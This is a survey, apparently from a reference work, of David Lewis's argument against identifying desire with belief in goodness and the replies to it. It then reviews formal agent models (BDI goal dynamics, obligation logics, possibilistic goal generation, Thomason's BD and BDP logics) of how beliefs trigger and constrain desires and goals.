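where V(A) is the value of A and P stands for probability. Values have to lie between 0 and 1 for this to make sense. Lewis also begins by treating goodness as all or nothing, so that a value of 0.8 reflects uncertainty about whether A is good and not a moderate amount of goodness.

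The equation has to hold for every set of beliefs a rational agent might have. As Hájek and Pettit stress, the proposition "A is good" stays the same across all of them. Evidence can change how likely A is to be good, but not which claim "A is good" expresses.

### How the contradiction arises

The derivation has four steps, in which P(X | A) means the probability of X given A.

1. When a rational agent learns A, its new probability for any proposition X is its old P(X | A). This is the standard rule for updating beliefs, called conditionalization.
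2. Learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Jeffrey's formula already used the probabilities given A, and these are the same after the agent learns A. Later writers call this property invariance.
3. By the thesis, V(A) equals the probability that A is good both before and after the agent learns A. Since V(A) has not changed, that probability has not changed either, so P(A is good | A) = P(A is good). In other words, the two propositions are probabilistically independent.
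4. The thesis has to hold whatever the agent has learned so far, so the two propositions must remain independent after any further evidence.

A proposition and the claim that it is good can stop being independent when an agent learns something new. Suppose an agent will toss a coin to decide whether to serve its guest coffee or tea, and that serving coffee is good if and only if the guest prefers coffee. Let A be "the agent serves coffee". The agent thinks the guest is equally likely to prefer either drink, so A and "A is good" each have probability 1/2 and are independent. A friend who knows both how the coin landed and what the guest likes then tells the agent that at least one of the two propositions is true.

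| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| coffee served, guest prefers coffee | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| coffee served, guest prefers tea | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| tea served, guest prefers coffee | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| tea served, guest prefers tea | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that serving coffee is good has risen to 2/3. But the probability that it is good given that the agent serves coffee is still 1/2, because only the top two rows count and they are still equally likely. The two propositions are no longer independent, so the thesis and invariance cannot both hold.

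The thesis fails in this example because all the agent's extra confidence that the guest prefers coffee comes from the case in which it serves tea. If it serves coffee, the friend's news gives it no information about what the guest likes. The value of serving coffee therefore stays at 1/2, whereas the thesis would require it to rise to 2/3.

Other news has a similar effect. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) uses the news that A and "A is good" are not both true. In the coffee example, the probability that A is good would then be 1/3, but the probability that A is good given A would be 0.

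An agent can avoid the contradiction only in special cases, such as when it is already certain whether A is true. Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion in a 1995 paper, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*.

### What depends on evidential decision theory

Conditionalization is common to most decision theories, but Lewis's reason for invariance comes from evidential decision theory, which uses Jeffrey's formula. The theory weights each outcome by its probability given A, even when A is a sign of the outcome but doesn't cause it. Causal decision theorists instead ask how likely the outcome would be if the agent made A true.

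The two approaches differ in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty but can't cause it to be empty, so causal decision theorists usually recommend taking both.

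On the causal theory, learning A can change the value of A. An agent that thinks the million is probably there at first values taking both boxes highly. If it then learns that it will take both, it concludes that the million is almost certainly not there, and the value falls to roughly the small sum. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, therefore suggest that a defender of the thesis could avoid the contradiction by measuring desires causally.

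Lewis was a causal decision theorist, but he thought the causal formula measures how worthwhile an act is to choose, while the evidential formula measures how desirable a state of affairs is. Winning a million dollars is desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

Adopting causal decision theory may also avoid Lewis's argument in fewer cases than it seems to. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, reconstructs the argument within two common versions of the theory, using agents that know the relevant chances or causal facts. A third version, imaging, avoids the contradiction by using the probability of the conditional "if A were true, the outcome would follow."

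But Williams thinks imaging gives bad advice. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets to toss a fair coin a great many times, but will send you to hell if it always lands heads. If you refuse, you get one sweet. On some theories of conditionals, it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, so it implies that you should play.

Some critics reject invariance but keep evidential decision theory. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that invariance is inconsistent with the standard form of Jeffrey's theory. Jeffrey measures how welcome the news of a proposition would be. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is never news, so he gives it a constant value. Once an agent is certain of A, hearing A is not news either. For example, someone already sure that they will survive the day won't be excited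 to hear it. V(A) must therefore move to the value of the tautology when the agent becomes certain of A.

This objection is partly about the scale on which we measure desires. Learning A need not change the agent's preferences among complete outcomes, even if it moves the zero point. But the thesis equates values with probabilities, so the choice of scale matters, and Jeffrey's choice leads to a different problem. Whenever an agent became certain of something, its confidence that the thing was good would have to take the same fixed value. An agent that learned that its friend had survived would have to be exactly as confident that this was good as it would have been that the friend's death was good, if it had learned of that instead.

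Lewis also defended invariance with an argument that does not depend on how we measure news. He held that a complete description of a possible world includes what is good in that world. His example is a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer terribly. He values this world highly because its description specifies that pain is good there, although he thinks it extremely unlikely to be actual. His beliefs about what is good therefore affect how probable he thinks each world is, but not how much he values it. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that such a description would have to specify whether its own truth would be good. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting such self-referential claims.

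### Valuing a thing on the supposition that it happens

In 1989, Huw Price proposed a different equation, in which the value of A is the probability that A is good *given A*. In the coffee example, this is 1/2 both before and after the friend's news, and it remains 1/2 if the agent then learns that it is serving coffee. The drawback is that an agent's plain belief that A is good no longer determines how much it wants A. After the friend's news, for example, the agent is 2/3 confident that serving coffee is good but values it at only 1/2.

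Lewis replied in *Desire as belief II* (1996) that Price's equation amounts to a different view. A complete description of a world settles whether that world is good, so Price's equation gives each world a value of 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that one of the worlds with value 1 is actual. The value of any proposition A is then, by Jeffrey's formula, P(G | A), the probability of G given A. Lewis called this view "Desire by Necessity" and said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism".

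Lewis did not try to refute the view that G is the same for every rational agent. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs him as reasoning that this view implies that any two rational agents with the same evidence and initial probabilities must want the same things. Lewis had aimed his original argument at a more modest opponent, who ties each agent's desires to its beliefs but allows different agents to value different things.

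Campbell thinks Price could let G vary from agent to agent. This would preserve the modest view, but a Humean could then ask why G should count as what an agent believes to be good rather than what it happens to want.

Campbell also argues that the original thesis already implies that the probability that A is good equals the probability of something good given A. If so, learning A could never break this equality, and Lewis's argument would fail. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell accepts that Lewis could use this as a separate argument against the thesis, though he considers it controversial.

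The original thesis has trouble with degrees of goodness even if we ignore Lewis's argument. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that you are sailing when two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so by the thesis the value of saving her is close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, which would put its value close to 2, but no probability can exceed 1. The thesis could fit these values only if you were at most 50 per cent confident that saving Ann would be good, which is absurd. Causal versions of the thesis have the same problem if they treat goodness as all or nothing.

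*Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome, 1991) replaces the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. Suppose it would be good to degree 10 if both friends survived and to degree 5 if only one did, and Bob has a 50 per cent chance of surviving whatever happens to Ann. The expected goodness of Ann's survival is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Broome thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this claim about desire, since they can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is.

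Broome gives up the idea that for each A there is a single proposition, "A is good", that the agent believes as strongly as it desires A. Williams thinks it natural to want more than Broome's view offers, because many of the beliefs that seem to motivate us are about particular acts, such as giving this money to charity, and not about complete worlds. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) treats Broome's view as the same one that Lewis found in Price and argues that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

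### Changing what "good" means or what an agent can learn

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but not his assumption that "A is good" always expresses the same proposition. On some ethical theories it doesn't. For example, if "A is good" means "I approve of A", what it expresses depends on who is speaking. A change in an agent's beliefs might also change which possibilities count as good, so that the value of A and the probability that A is good stay equal.

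Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". For almost any value that an agent gives to A, we can find some proposition with the same probability, but that is no reason to think the proposition is that A is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that an ethical theory can supply a reason. On one form of consequentialism, the right act for an agent is the one with the highest expected goodness according to that agent's own probabilities. This theory gives a reason, independent of the equation, for what counts as right for the agent to change with its beliefs.

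The approach has a drawback when people disagree. If I call something good, I report my approval, and if you deny it, you report your disapproval, so we haven't contradicted each other. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we could still learn from the difference if we assume that our minds work alike, since one of us has then probably made a mistake. They also admit that their proposal may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view, since he mainly wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world independent of those desires.

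Another way to block Lewis's argument is to restrict what an agent can learn. His proof requires that an agent could learn "A or A is good" and nothing more. Williams doubts that every proposition can be an agent's total evidence, even if agents always update by conditionalization.

Bradley and List make the restriction precise in a model that describes each possible world by two components, one for the non-evaluative facts and one for what is good. In the coffee example, the guest's preference would be one of the facts, and the evaluative component would settle whether it is good to give guests what they prefer. If the two components are independent and the agent learns only non-evaluative facts, it never changes its mind about what is good. The thesis and invariance are then consistent, at least for non-evaluative propositions whose goodness depends only on the evaluative component.

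This model suits an agent whose evaluative beliefs don't change in response to factual evidence, but not one that treats other people's moral judgements as evidence about what is good. For the second kind of agent, Bradley and List recommend giving up invariance. They imagine a decathlete who is poor at sprinting but good at the high jump, and so would prefer a standard of athletic merit that favours jumpers. If the athlete learned they would do well in the sprint, they might instead prefer one that favours sprinters.

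### What an agent that maximises expected value can still do

An agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected value can change how much it values an action in response to evidence without violating Lewis's result. If an agent that wants ice cream learns that the shop is probably closed, its chance of getting ice cream there might fall from 0.8 to 0.1. The value of going would fall too, but the agent would still want ice cream as much as before.

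It can also learn about what is good. If the agent with the guest notices a well-used coffee grinder in the guest's kitchen, it might become 90 per cent confident that the guest prefers coffee. As long as the grinder is not also evidence about which drink the agent will serve, the value of serving coffee rises to 0.9. The value and the belief are equal and change together, as the thesis requires. They differ only when evidence connects the guest's preference to the agent's choice, as the friend's news does. A designer should therefore calculate the value of serving coffee from the probability that the guest prefers coffee *given that the agent serves it*, rather than copying it from the agent's overall confidence in the guest's preference.

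Lewis's proof takes the values of complete outcomes as given. In this example, the agent assigns 1 to outcomes in which the guest gets the preferred drink and 0 to the rest. A Humean can call this a standing desire to please the guest. Someone who thinks beliefs can produce desires can say the agent values those outcomes because it believes pleasing guests is good. The proof is compatible with either explanation, because it rules out only an exact match between value and belief that holds for every proposition and after all possible evidence.

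## Beliefs as conditions that trigger desires and obligations

Lewis's argument concerns beliefs about what is good, but the rules designers write for agents usually start from beliefs about ordinary facts. A desire rule might have the condition "the agent has no food" and the conclusion "the agent has food". An obligation rule might go from "the agent has signed a contract" to "the agent does what the contract requires". The food rule needs to specify that the agent has no food now and wants some later, because otherwise its conclusion would contradict its condition.

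Suppose two robots look into the same refrigerator and both come to believe that it is empty. The first keeps house for a family and has the rule "if the refrigerator is empty, fill it". The second prepares vacant flats for new tenants and has the rule "if the refrigerator is empty, switch it off". The first robot now wants to buy food, and the second wants to switch the refrigerator off. Their rules explain this difference, since they share the same belief about the refrigerator. But if the refrigerator had been full, neither robot would have formed its desire, even though both would still have had their rules. The belief determines which of a robot's rules applies, and that rule determines what the robot then wants.

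Obligation rules work the same way. Purchasing agents at two companies may each believe that their company has signed a contract. If one has a rule that signing a contract creates an obligation to pay, it gains a motive to pay. The other may have only a belief rule, from which it concludes that the supplier expects the money. It can predict a complaint, but it has no motive to pay unless it wants to avoid complaints.

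*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025), a formal vocabulary for describing agents' mental states, includes an axiom that every belief motivates something. This is hard to accept literally, since most people's beliefs about the capital of Mongolia don't move them to do anything. In the ontology's more modest example, the belief that a store is open may trigger a mental process that affects the desire to buy groceries. Two agents could share this belief but differ in the process it triggers, as the robots do.

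### Whether the rule is itself a belief

Someone who thinks that beliefs can motivate may object that a different belief motivates the family's robot. The robot may have its rule because it believes that families ought to have food in the house, or the rule may simply be that belief. The robots then agree about the refrigerator but have different beliefs about what an empty refrigerator gives them reason to do. Gregory, who identifies desires with beliefs about reasons, could describe the case this way.

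We can test the objection by storing the rule as a belief. Suppose the designer deletes the desire rule and gives the robot the belief that if the refrigerator is empty, there is a reason to fill it. The robot sees that the refrigerator is empty and concludes that there is a reason to fill it. It now has one more belief, but it does nothing, because it has no rule that turns beliefs about reasons into desires. The designer could add the belief that one ought to want whatever one has reason to do, but the robot would only conclude that it ought to want to fill the refrigerator. The program has to contain a step, other than a belief, that takes a belief as input and gives a desire as output.

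This gives the Humean view only limited support. The robot also needs a rule to infer "there is no milk" from "the refrigerator is empty", and nobody concludes from this that beliefs cannot produce beliefs. So a rule that leads to a desire need not itself be a desire just because it isn't a belief. Smith and Korsgaard were discussing whether rationality requires any rules of this kind, and the robot examples do not settle that question.

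A better reason for counting the rules as part of the agent's motives is that they don't respond to evidence. *Goal Generation with Relevant and Trusted Beliefs* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2008) describes agents in which new information changes the strength of beliefs, and therefore of desires, but never the rules that lead from one to the other. No evidence could persuade such an agent that it was wrong to want food when it had none, so its rule is not much like a belief. The objection to counting the rules as motives would be stronger if an agent gave up its rule on learning that most of the food it bought went to waste, though a Humean would then look for a more general desire not to waste food.

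### From a desire to an intention

A triggered desire may never become an intention. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (2007), the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri analyse how beliefs turn a desire into an intention. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) had set out the stages in a talk with the same title. They hold that a cognitive agent cannot activate, maintain or pursue any goal without beliefs that support it. Beliefs can be necessary in this sense without being sufficient. Their use of "goal" includes desires. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, call the process that leads from desire to intention "desire processing", which is closer to the usage here.

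Suppose Marta comes home, sees that there is nothing to eat and wants to have food in the house. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call her belief that there is no food a motivating belief, and it could have activated her desire in either of two ways. It is a triggering belief if bare shelves make her want to stock up because she already associates the two. Or she might already have had a conditional desire to have food whenever she runs out, in which case her belief that the condition was met is a conditional belief. A Humean would say that every desire rule works in the second way, but even a triggering belief depends on an association that Marta already had.

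Marta then evaluates the desire. It becomes pursuable unless she has an assessment belief that counts against it, such as the belief that there is a lasagne in the freezer, that her husband is already on his way back with the shopping, or that she has no way of getting food. Tonight she holds none of these beliefs.

She still has to choose this desire over others. She had hoped to see a film, and she believes that she can't do both because the supermarket closes at nine. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call this an instrumental incompatibility, since the two aims compete for her time. Wanting to eat tomorrow and wanting to fast tomorrow would be terminally incompatible, because no possible world could satisfy both. They also count two goals as incompatible when both are means to the same end, such as going shopping and ordering a delivery, because pursuing both would be superfluous.

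Marta believes shopping will take an hour and some money, both of which she can spare. She decides between the supermarket and the film based on her beliefs about how valuable and urgent each is. The film is on all week, so she chooses the supermarket.

Before she can act, she needs a belief about means, in this case that driving to the supermarket will get her food. She must also not believe that she cannot drive or that the car has no petrol. Once her desire meets these conditions, it is executable and she can leave the house.

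Paglieri and Castelfranchi define an intention in terms of these stages. To intend to have food, Marta must have chosen that goal, have the further goal of driving to the supermarket, and believe that driving there is a means to having food. Her intention is directed at the future if she has chosen to drive later, and at the present if driving is already executable. They build intention from goals and beliefs, whereas Bratman treated it as a basic state alongside belief and desire. Writers who use their account disagree about where intention begins. Herzig and Lorini equate intention with the chosen stage, while a project in the *Proceedings of the Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016) equates it with the executable stage.

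Many of the conditions in this account require the agent to lack a particular belief. Marta only has to lack the belief that she can't get food; she doesn't have to believe that she can. An agent that has never considered whether something is possible may therefore get through evaluation more easily than one that knows a lot about it.

An agent's beliefs still matter after it has chosen a goal. In *Reasons*, Castelfranchi (1996) linked the revision of goals to the beliefs that support them. For example, Marta stays at home when her husband phones to say he has bought food.

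Paglieri and Castelfranchi leave open whether the beliefs about value are really beliefs, or whether ordinary preferences could play the same role. If Marta chooses food over the film because she prefers it, a motive that did not come from a belief enters the process at that point. They also ask whether emotional arousal might activate a goal without a belief, which would require them to weaken their claim that every goal needs one.

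### Obligations and norms as further sources of goals

Marta might also go shopping because she promised to, even if she doesn't want to go. According to *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, which analyses the same process of intention formation, an intention does not have to come from a desire.

Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, complain, as Wassel and Thomason do, that research on agents neglects how desires become goals. In their architecture, goals come from desires, obligations and norms. Obligations usually result from something the agent has done, such as promising or placing an order, and carry a penalty if the agent doesn't fulfil them. Norms, such as the rules for university lecturers, belong to a group or a role and tend to last longer. The agent weighs these sources against each other using its beliefs and existing goals, and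 adopts new goals or drops old ones. A separate process then turns goals into intentions.

All obligations in their logic are conditional. They write O(p | q) for an obligation that p should hold if q does, with labels for who owes it, to whom, and which organisation enforces it. For example, q might be that the agent has ordered a book, and p that it pays for it. They define these obligations by comparing possible worlds according to the penalties the agent would face. O(p | q) holds if worlds where the agent orders and pays are better than worlds where it orders and doesn't pay, and if it pays in all the best worlds where it orders. They express an obligation without a condition by using a q that is always true. The condition can also be that the agent has violated another obligation, so the logic can express a duty to pay a fine.

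The condition q is a fact, not a belief. An agent that has forgotten its order still owes the money, but the obligation won't lead it to pay. An agent that mistakenly believes it placed an order may pay money it doesn't owe. So an agent can have an obligation without any belief about it, but the obligation affects what the agent does only if the agent believes it exists. This is one way obligations differ from desires, which exist only within the agent.

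Dignum and colleagues illustrate the architecture with a software agent that has to buy a book as cheaply as possible. It bids $35 on eBay and also commits to buying from a broker, El Cheapo, if the broker can find a copy for under $30. Its owner then tells it that the book must arrive by Monday, so it orders a copy from Amazon for $40. Right afterwards, it learns that its eBay bid has won and that El Cheapo has found a copy for $28. The agent now has obligations to three sellers, and its owner can't afford more than $50.

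Cancelling the Amazon order would carry the heaviest penalty, $10, so the agent's obligations favour paying Amazon. Its norms put public commitments first, so they favour paying eBay, where failing to pay would damage its owner's public reputation. Its desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, where the total would be $38 even with Amazon's cancellation fee. The agent's beliefs about what it ordered make it aware of all these motives, but they don't determine which one it should act on.

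Dignum and colleagues point out that, by a theorem of Kenneth Arrow's, no general method for combining the three rankings can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. One of these conditions is that no single ranking always prevails. A designer could give up that condition, making the agent "dutiful" if obligations always came first, "social" if norms did, and "hedonistic" if desires did. A designer could also score everything on a common scale, but the weights would then be fixed, and gaining $10 should matter less to an agent that already has plenty of money. Dignum and colleagues suggest the simple rule of choosing whatever at least two of the three rankings favor. This rule doesn't settle the book example, because each ranking favors a different seller.

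The agent eventually resolves the conflict without ranking its motives. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee. It then offers to pay on eBay, but discovers that the seller misdescribed the goods, so it can cancel its bid. Nothing now conflicts with buying the copy from El Cheapo, and the agent buys it. This solution depends on both negotiation and luck, and an agent that was less persuasive or less lucky would still need some way to settle the conflict.

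### Beliefs that the agent only partly trusts

An agent may doubt the information that triggers a desire. In *Belief-Goal Relationships in Possibilistic Goal Generation* (2010), da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi give beliefs and desires degrees between 0 and 1. A rule can have a belief and another desire as its conditions, and it supports its conclusion to the degree

min(degree of belief, degree of desire),

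which means whichever of the two is smaller. If a rule has only a belief as its condition, the degree of belief sets the degree of the desire.

In one example, Dr Gent learns from a completely reliable source that a conference in Lisbon has accepted his paper. His co-author, Dr Flaky, had promised to present it but now says he is unavailable. Flaky often changes his mind, so Gent believes this only to degree 0.75. Under one of Gent's rules, he wants to present the paper himself if the conference has accepted it and Flaky is unavailable. His degree of belief in both conditions together is min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, so his desire to present the paper also has degree 0.75.

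By another rule, the acceptance and the desire to present the paper produce a desire for a flight and a hotel room, also with degree min(1, 0.75) = 0.75. When one desire leads to another in this way, doubt about the original belief limits the degree of every desire in the chain. Gent's desire to pay the registration fee depends only on the acceptance, so it has degree 1.

Gent wants the flight and the room together to degree 0.75, but his desire for the flight considered alone has degree 0. Under their definition, a desire has a positive degree only if every situation that would satisfy it is desirable to some degree. One situation that would satisfy the desire for the flight is having a flight but no room, without presenting the paper or paying the fee, and this has no value for Gent.

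The degree of desire matches a degree of belief here, but this is not the equation Lewis attacked. Gent's belief is about Flaky's plans, not about whether presenting the paper would be good, and the match depends on a particular rule.

In their 2008 paper, da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi interpret the degree as how well justified a desire is, not how much it matters. Each desire can also have a separate utility, and one way they value a set of desires is to multiply each desire's utility by its degree and add the results. If presenting the paper had a utility of 8, it would contribute 8 × 0.75 = 6 to the total. More evidence that Flaky is staying at home could raise that contribution to 8, but the utility itself doesn't come from Gent's beliefs.

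The 2008 paper also gives a formula for updating beliefs. If an agent believes something to degree B and a source it trusts to degree α confirms it, the new degree is B × (1 − α) + α. If the source denies it, the new degree is B × (1 − α). For example, suppose a buyer wants a particular house if it has a garden, and believes to degree 0.5 that it does. If a source trusted to degree 0.6 confirms this, the belief rises to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8. If a source trusted to degree 0.5 then denies it, the belief falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the desire for the house had no other conditions, it would rise and fall with this belief.

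In this model, desires depend on beliefs but not the reverse, which rules out wishful thinking. Boella and colleagues, who included da Costa Pereira, later allowed an exception, letting an agent's desires decide between beliefs it has equal reason to hold.

The 2008 model also allows some beliefs to be more relevant to a desire than others. The agent considers only conditions that it trusts enough and that no other condition outranks. Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi describe a surgeon who wants to operate if a patient is in danger of death and is not a child, severely anaemic or allergic to anaesthesia. She ranks the danger and the allergy as equally important, and relies only on information that she trusts completely. She is certain that the patient is in danger. A nurse, whom she trusts to degree 0.8, reports an allergy, so the surgeon's confidence that there is no allergy is only 0.2.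 She therefore disregards that condition, and her desire to operate has degree 1, provided she is fully willing to take responsibility.

They admit that this looks risky but say that operating is the only chance of saving the patient. That may be a good reason to operate, but the formula gives this result for a different reason. It ignores the allergy because the surgeon doubts that the patient is free of it, when that doubt should make her more cautious. The 2010 formula has the opposite fault. It takes the least certain condition into account, so the nurse's report would leave the surgeon with no desire to operate. Neither formula lets her weigh the risk from the anaesthetic against the risk of doing nothing.

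### Where the first goals come from

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi also allow rules without conditions, which give the agent a desire of a fixed strength regardless of what it believes. This is the simplest way to give an agent its first desires, but it does not explain them.

*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) discusses the principle, from Conte and Castelfranchi's work on social action, that an agent adopts a goal or norm only if it believes that doing so will serve a goal it already has. For example, an agent might help another because it expects to need help later. This plausibly explains why self-interested agents cooperate, but it can't explain all of an agent's goals, because each goal would require an earlier one. An agent that began with no goals could never adopt any.

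Pezzulo and Castelfranchi proposed that agents form goals by comparing actual or imagined situations with their drives. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged might imagine being at a charger and make that its goal. As Botelho and colleagues point out, this explains the goal by another motive, the drive. A Humean can accept that, since the explanation has to end somewhere and a drive the agent never chose is a reasonable place.

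Botelho and colleagues instead try to start with an agent that has no motives. Its first component, the executor, follows a program without representing any goal. A second component, the observer, records the executor's actions and the resulting states of the world, then identifies facts that are true at the end of every run but not all the time. It infers that the agent behaves as if those facts were its goal. A third component, the adopter, uses the observer's results to shape the agent's later behaviour.

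Botelho and colleagues tested the agent on a simulated table with three blocks and four places to put them. From each of 120 starting arrangements, the executor stacked the blocks so that A was on B and B was on C. The observer worked out from the records what each action does and inferred that the goal was to have A on B, B on C, and nothing on A. In one run, the executor had put A on B and then had to take it off again. A planning algorithm given the inferred goal and the descriptions of the actions avoided such unnecessary moves.

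The observer's task was easier because it knew when each run had ended and every run was successful. It also mistook having nothing on A for a goal, as Botelho and colleagues acknowledge, when this is probably just a result of A being at the top of the stack. If the executor scratched the table in every run, the same method would lead the observer to conclude that a scratched table was one of the agent's goals.

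The observer gives the agent a belief about itself, that it acts as if it wanted the blocks stacked. Botelho and colleagues accept that a system could have this belief and behave exactly as before. For the belief to affect what the agent does, the adopter has to follow a rule such as "if I behave as if I wanted something, pursue it", and the programmers have to supply that rule. The family's robot needed the same kind of step to get from a belief about reasons to a desire.

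Still, if the instrumental principle applies to every possible agent, this agent is a counterexample, because it did not adopt the goal of stacking blocks to serve an earlier goal. A Humean might reply that the agent wanted the blocks stacked all along, since Smith defines desires partly by what they dispose an agent to do, and the executor reliably stacked the blocks wherever they started. Botelho and colleagues would say that we can describe a thermostat as having a goal in the same way, although its control program determines what it does. They don't think it matters whether the agent really had goals beforehand. Whether or not it already had the goal, the agent found it in its own behaviour only because its programmers had written an executor that stacked blocks.

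## Beliefs as limits on which desires become goals

Someone who would like a long vacation may find that they can't get the time off work. They still want the vacation, but it would be foolish to start booking hotels. So beliefs can keep a desire from becoming a goal, as well as trigger desires. *Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2000) sets out a logic for agents that derive their goals under limits of this kind.

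He calls an agent's initial desires wishes, and the ones that survive as practical goals wants. He thinks this is roughly how English speakers use "I'd like" and "I want". A wish may fail because of a belief, as with the vacation. It may also conflict with another wish, as when someone would like to travel and to save more money this year but believes they can't do both. Or it may conflict with an intention, as when someone would like a nap but has a plane to catch.

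A belief that rules out one wish can allow another to become a goal. If the would-be traveller learns that they can't get time off, the trip no longer conflicts with saving money, so saving becomes a goal. But the belief didn't produce this goal by itself, because the traveller already wished to save.

Sometimes an agent can't tell which wishes to give up until it starts planning. Thomason describes a traveller who chooses an itinerary and then finds, while planning it, that the trip is too expensive and involves too much time in transit. The sensible response is to visit fewer places. A classical planning program can't make this change because its goals are fixed in advance.

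### Beliefs and desires as rules in one system

Thomason begins with a logic called BD, for belief and desire, which leaves out planning. It represents both attitudes as default rules, because both can be provisional. For example, a parent has a reason to believe that the porch light is on, because it was on when she last looked, and a reason to believe that it is off, because she asked her daughter to turn it off. The daughter is pretty reliable, so all things considered the parent believes the light is off. Wishes are provisional, like the parent's two reasons, while wants are settled, like her final belief. An extension in BD therefore contains the agent's settled beliefs and its wants.

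His main example is a hiker with three rules:

1. Belief rule: it will rain.
2. Belief rule: if it rains, the hiker gets wet.
3. Desire rule: if it rains, the hiker does not get wet.

Rule 1 has no condition, so the hiker can apply it immediately and add "rain". Rules 2 and 3 now both have their condition met. If the hiker treats them as equals, there are two extensions:

{rain, wet} and {rain, not wet}.

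The hiker reaches the second one by applying rule 3 first. Rule 2 then can't be applied, because it would contradict "not wet". Ordinary default logic allows this wishful thinking, in which the hiker concludes that they will stay dry in the rain only because they would prefer to.

Thomason removes the unwanted extension by restricting desire rules. Before applying one, the agent takes everything it has concluded so far and adds the conclusions of any belief rules whose conditions it has already concluded. If this set contradicts the desire rule's conclusion, the agent may not apply the desire rule. Here the hiker has concluded "rain", which is the condition of rule 2, and that rule's conclusion, "wet", contradicts "not wet". Only {rain, wet} is left. The desire rule is blocked even though the forecast is a guess, because disliking wet clothes is no evidence that the forecast is wrong.

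The order in which the agent checks its rules can change which goals it adopts. Suppose the hiker wished to stay dry, whatever the weather. If they considered this wish before applying rule 1, they would not yet have concluded "rain", so rule 2 would not yet apply, and they could add "not wet". A designer can prevent this by making the agent apply its belief rules first.

Although "not wet" is missing from the remaining extension, the hiker still dislikes getting wet. According to *A Puzzle About Desire*, some plausible conditions on an ideally rational person imply that she never desires the opposite of what she believes, yet it isn't irrational to want something to be true while believing that it is false. A designer can handle this difficulty simply by distinguishing wishes from wants. The hiker keeps rule 3, and so still wishes not to get wet, but can't turn that wish into a goal.

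### A wish that contradicts no belief

Putting beliefs first doesn't help with Thomason's next example. A customer in a café has two rules:

1. Desire rule: the customer has decaf.
2. Belief rule: if the customer has decaf, then decaf is available.

The customer has no other beliefs about what the café serves, so nothing contradicts rule 1. They apply it and add "has decaf". Rule 2 now has its condition met, and the only extension is

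{has decaf, decaf is available}.

The customer has concluded that the café serves decaf because they would like some.

Rule 2 is true, since nobody can have decaf where there isn't any. The mistake is treating the customer's wish for decaf as evidence. Applying belief rules first does not prevent this, because rule 2 cannot apply until the customer has applied the desire rule.

Stopping the agent from ever applying belief rules to things it desires would be too drastic. In another version of the example, the customer believes that coffee is available, and that decaf is available if coffee is. They want decaf if there is coffee, and they have the rule "if I have decaf, I order it", so they conclude that they will order decaf. That seems a sensible way to get from a wish to an action, but the rule about ordering has the same form as the rule that led to "decaf is available". The rules don't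 record the relevant difference, which is that the customer can decide what to order but not what the café stocks.

Thomason doesn't conclude that BD is unsound. The extension is harmless if we read it as describing the best outcome the customer's beliefs allow, because the café does have decaf in that outcome. But knowing which outcome would be best is of little use without knowing how to bring it about.

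### Requiring a plan that leads to the goal

His fuller logic, BDP, adds planning. Statements about the world now have times attached, so that the agent can distinguish how things are at the start from how they are after each step of its plan. Desires usually concern how things will eventually be. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to work, and effects. The agent then proceeds in three stages:

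1. It applies its belief and desire rules as in BD. In simple cases this gives it a description of the present situation and a set of things to bring about.
2. It adds a sequence of actions. The result is a candidate, which Thomason calls a proto-plan.
3. It sets its desire rules aside and works out what follows from its beliefs and the chosen actions alone. It keeps the candidate only if everything in it follows, including the goals.

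A customer believes that the café has coffee and that a café with coffee has decaf. The candidate contains these beliefs, the goal of having decaf and the action of ordering it. Without the desire rule, the customer still concludes that decaf is available, and ordering decaf where it is available results in having it. Everything in the candidate therefore follows without the rule, so the customer keeps the candidate.

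The customer with no beliefs about the café's stock can form a similar candidate, which contains "decaf is available" and the action of ordering. But once they set the desire aside, they have no basis for "decaf is available", so it doesn't follow that ordering will get them decaf. No other plan does better, so the desire doesn't become a goal.

The same test applies to someone who has left an umbrella at home and wants it within the hour. Believing that the umbrella is at home now doesn't contradict having it later, so if wanting something were enough to conclude that it would happen, the owner could plan to stand and wait for the umbrella. This plan fails in BDP because the umbrella's arrival doesn't follow from the owner's beliefs and an hour of waiting.

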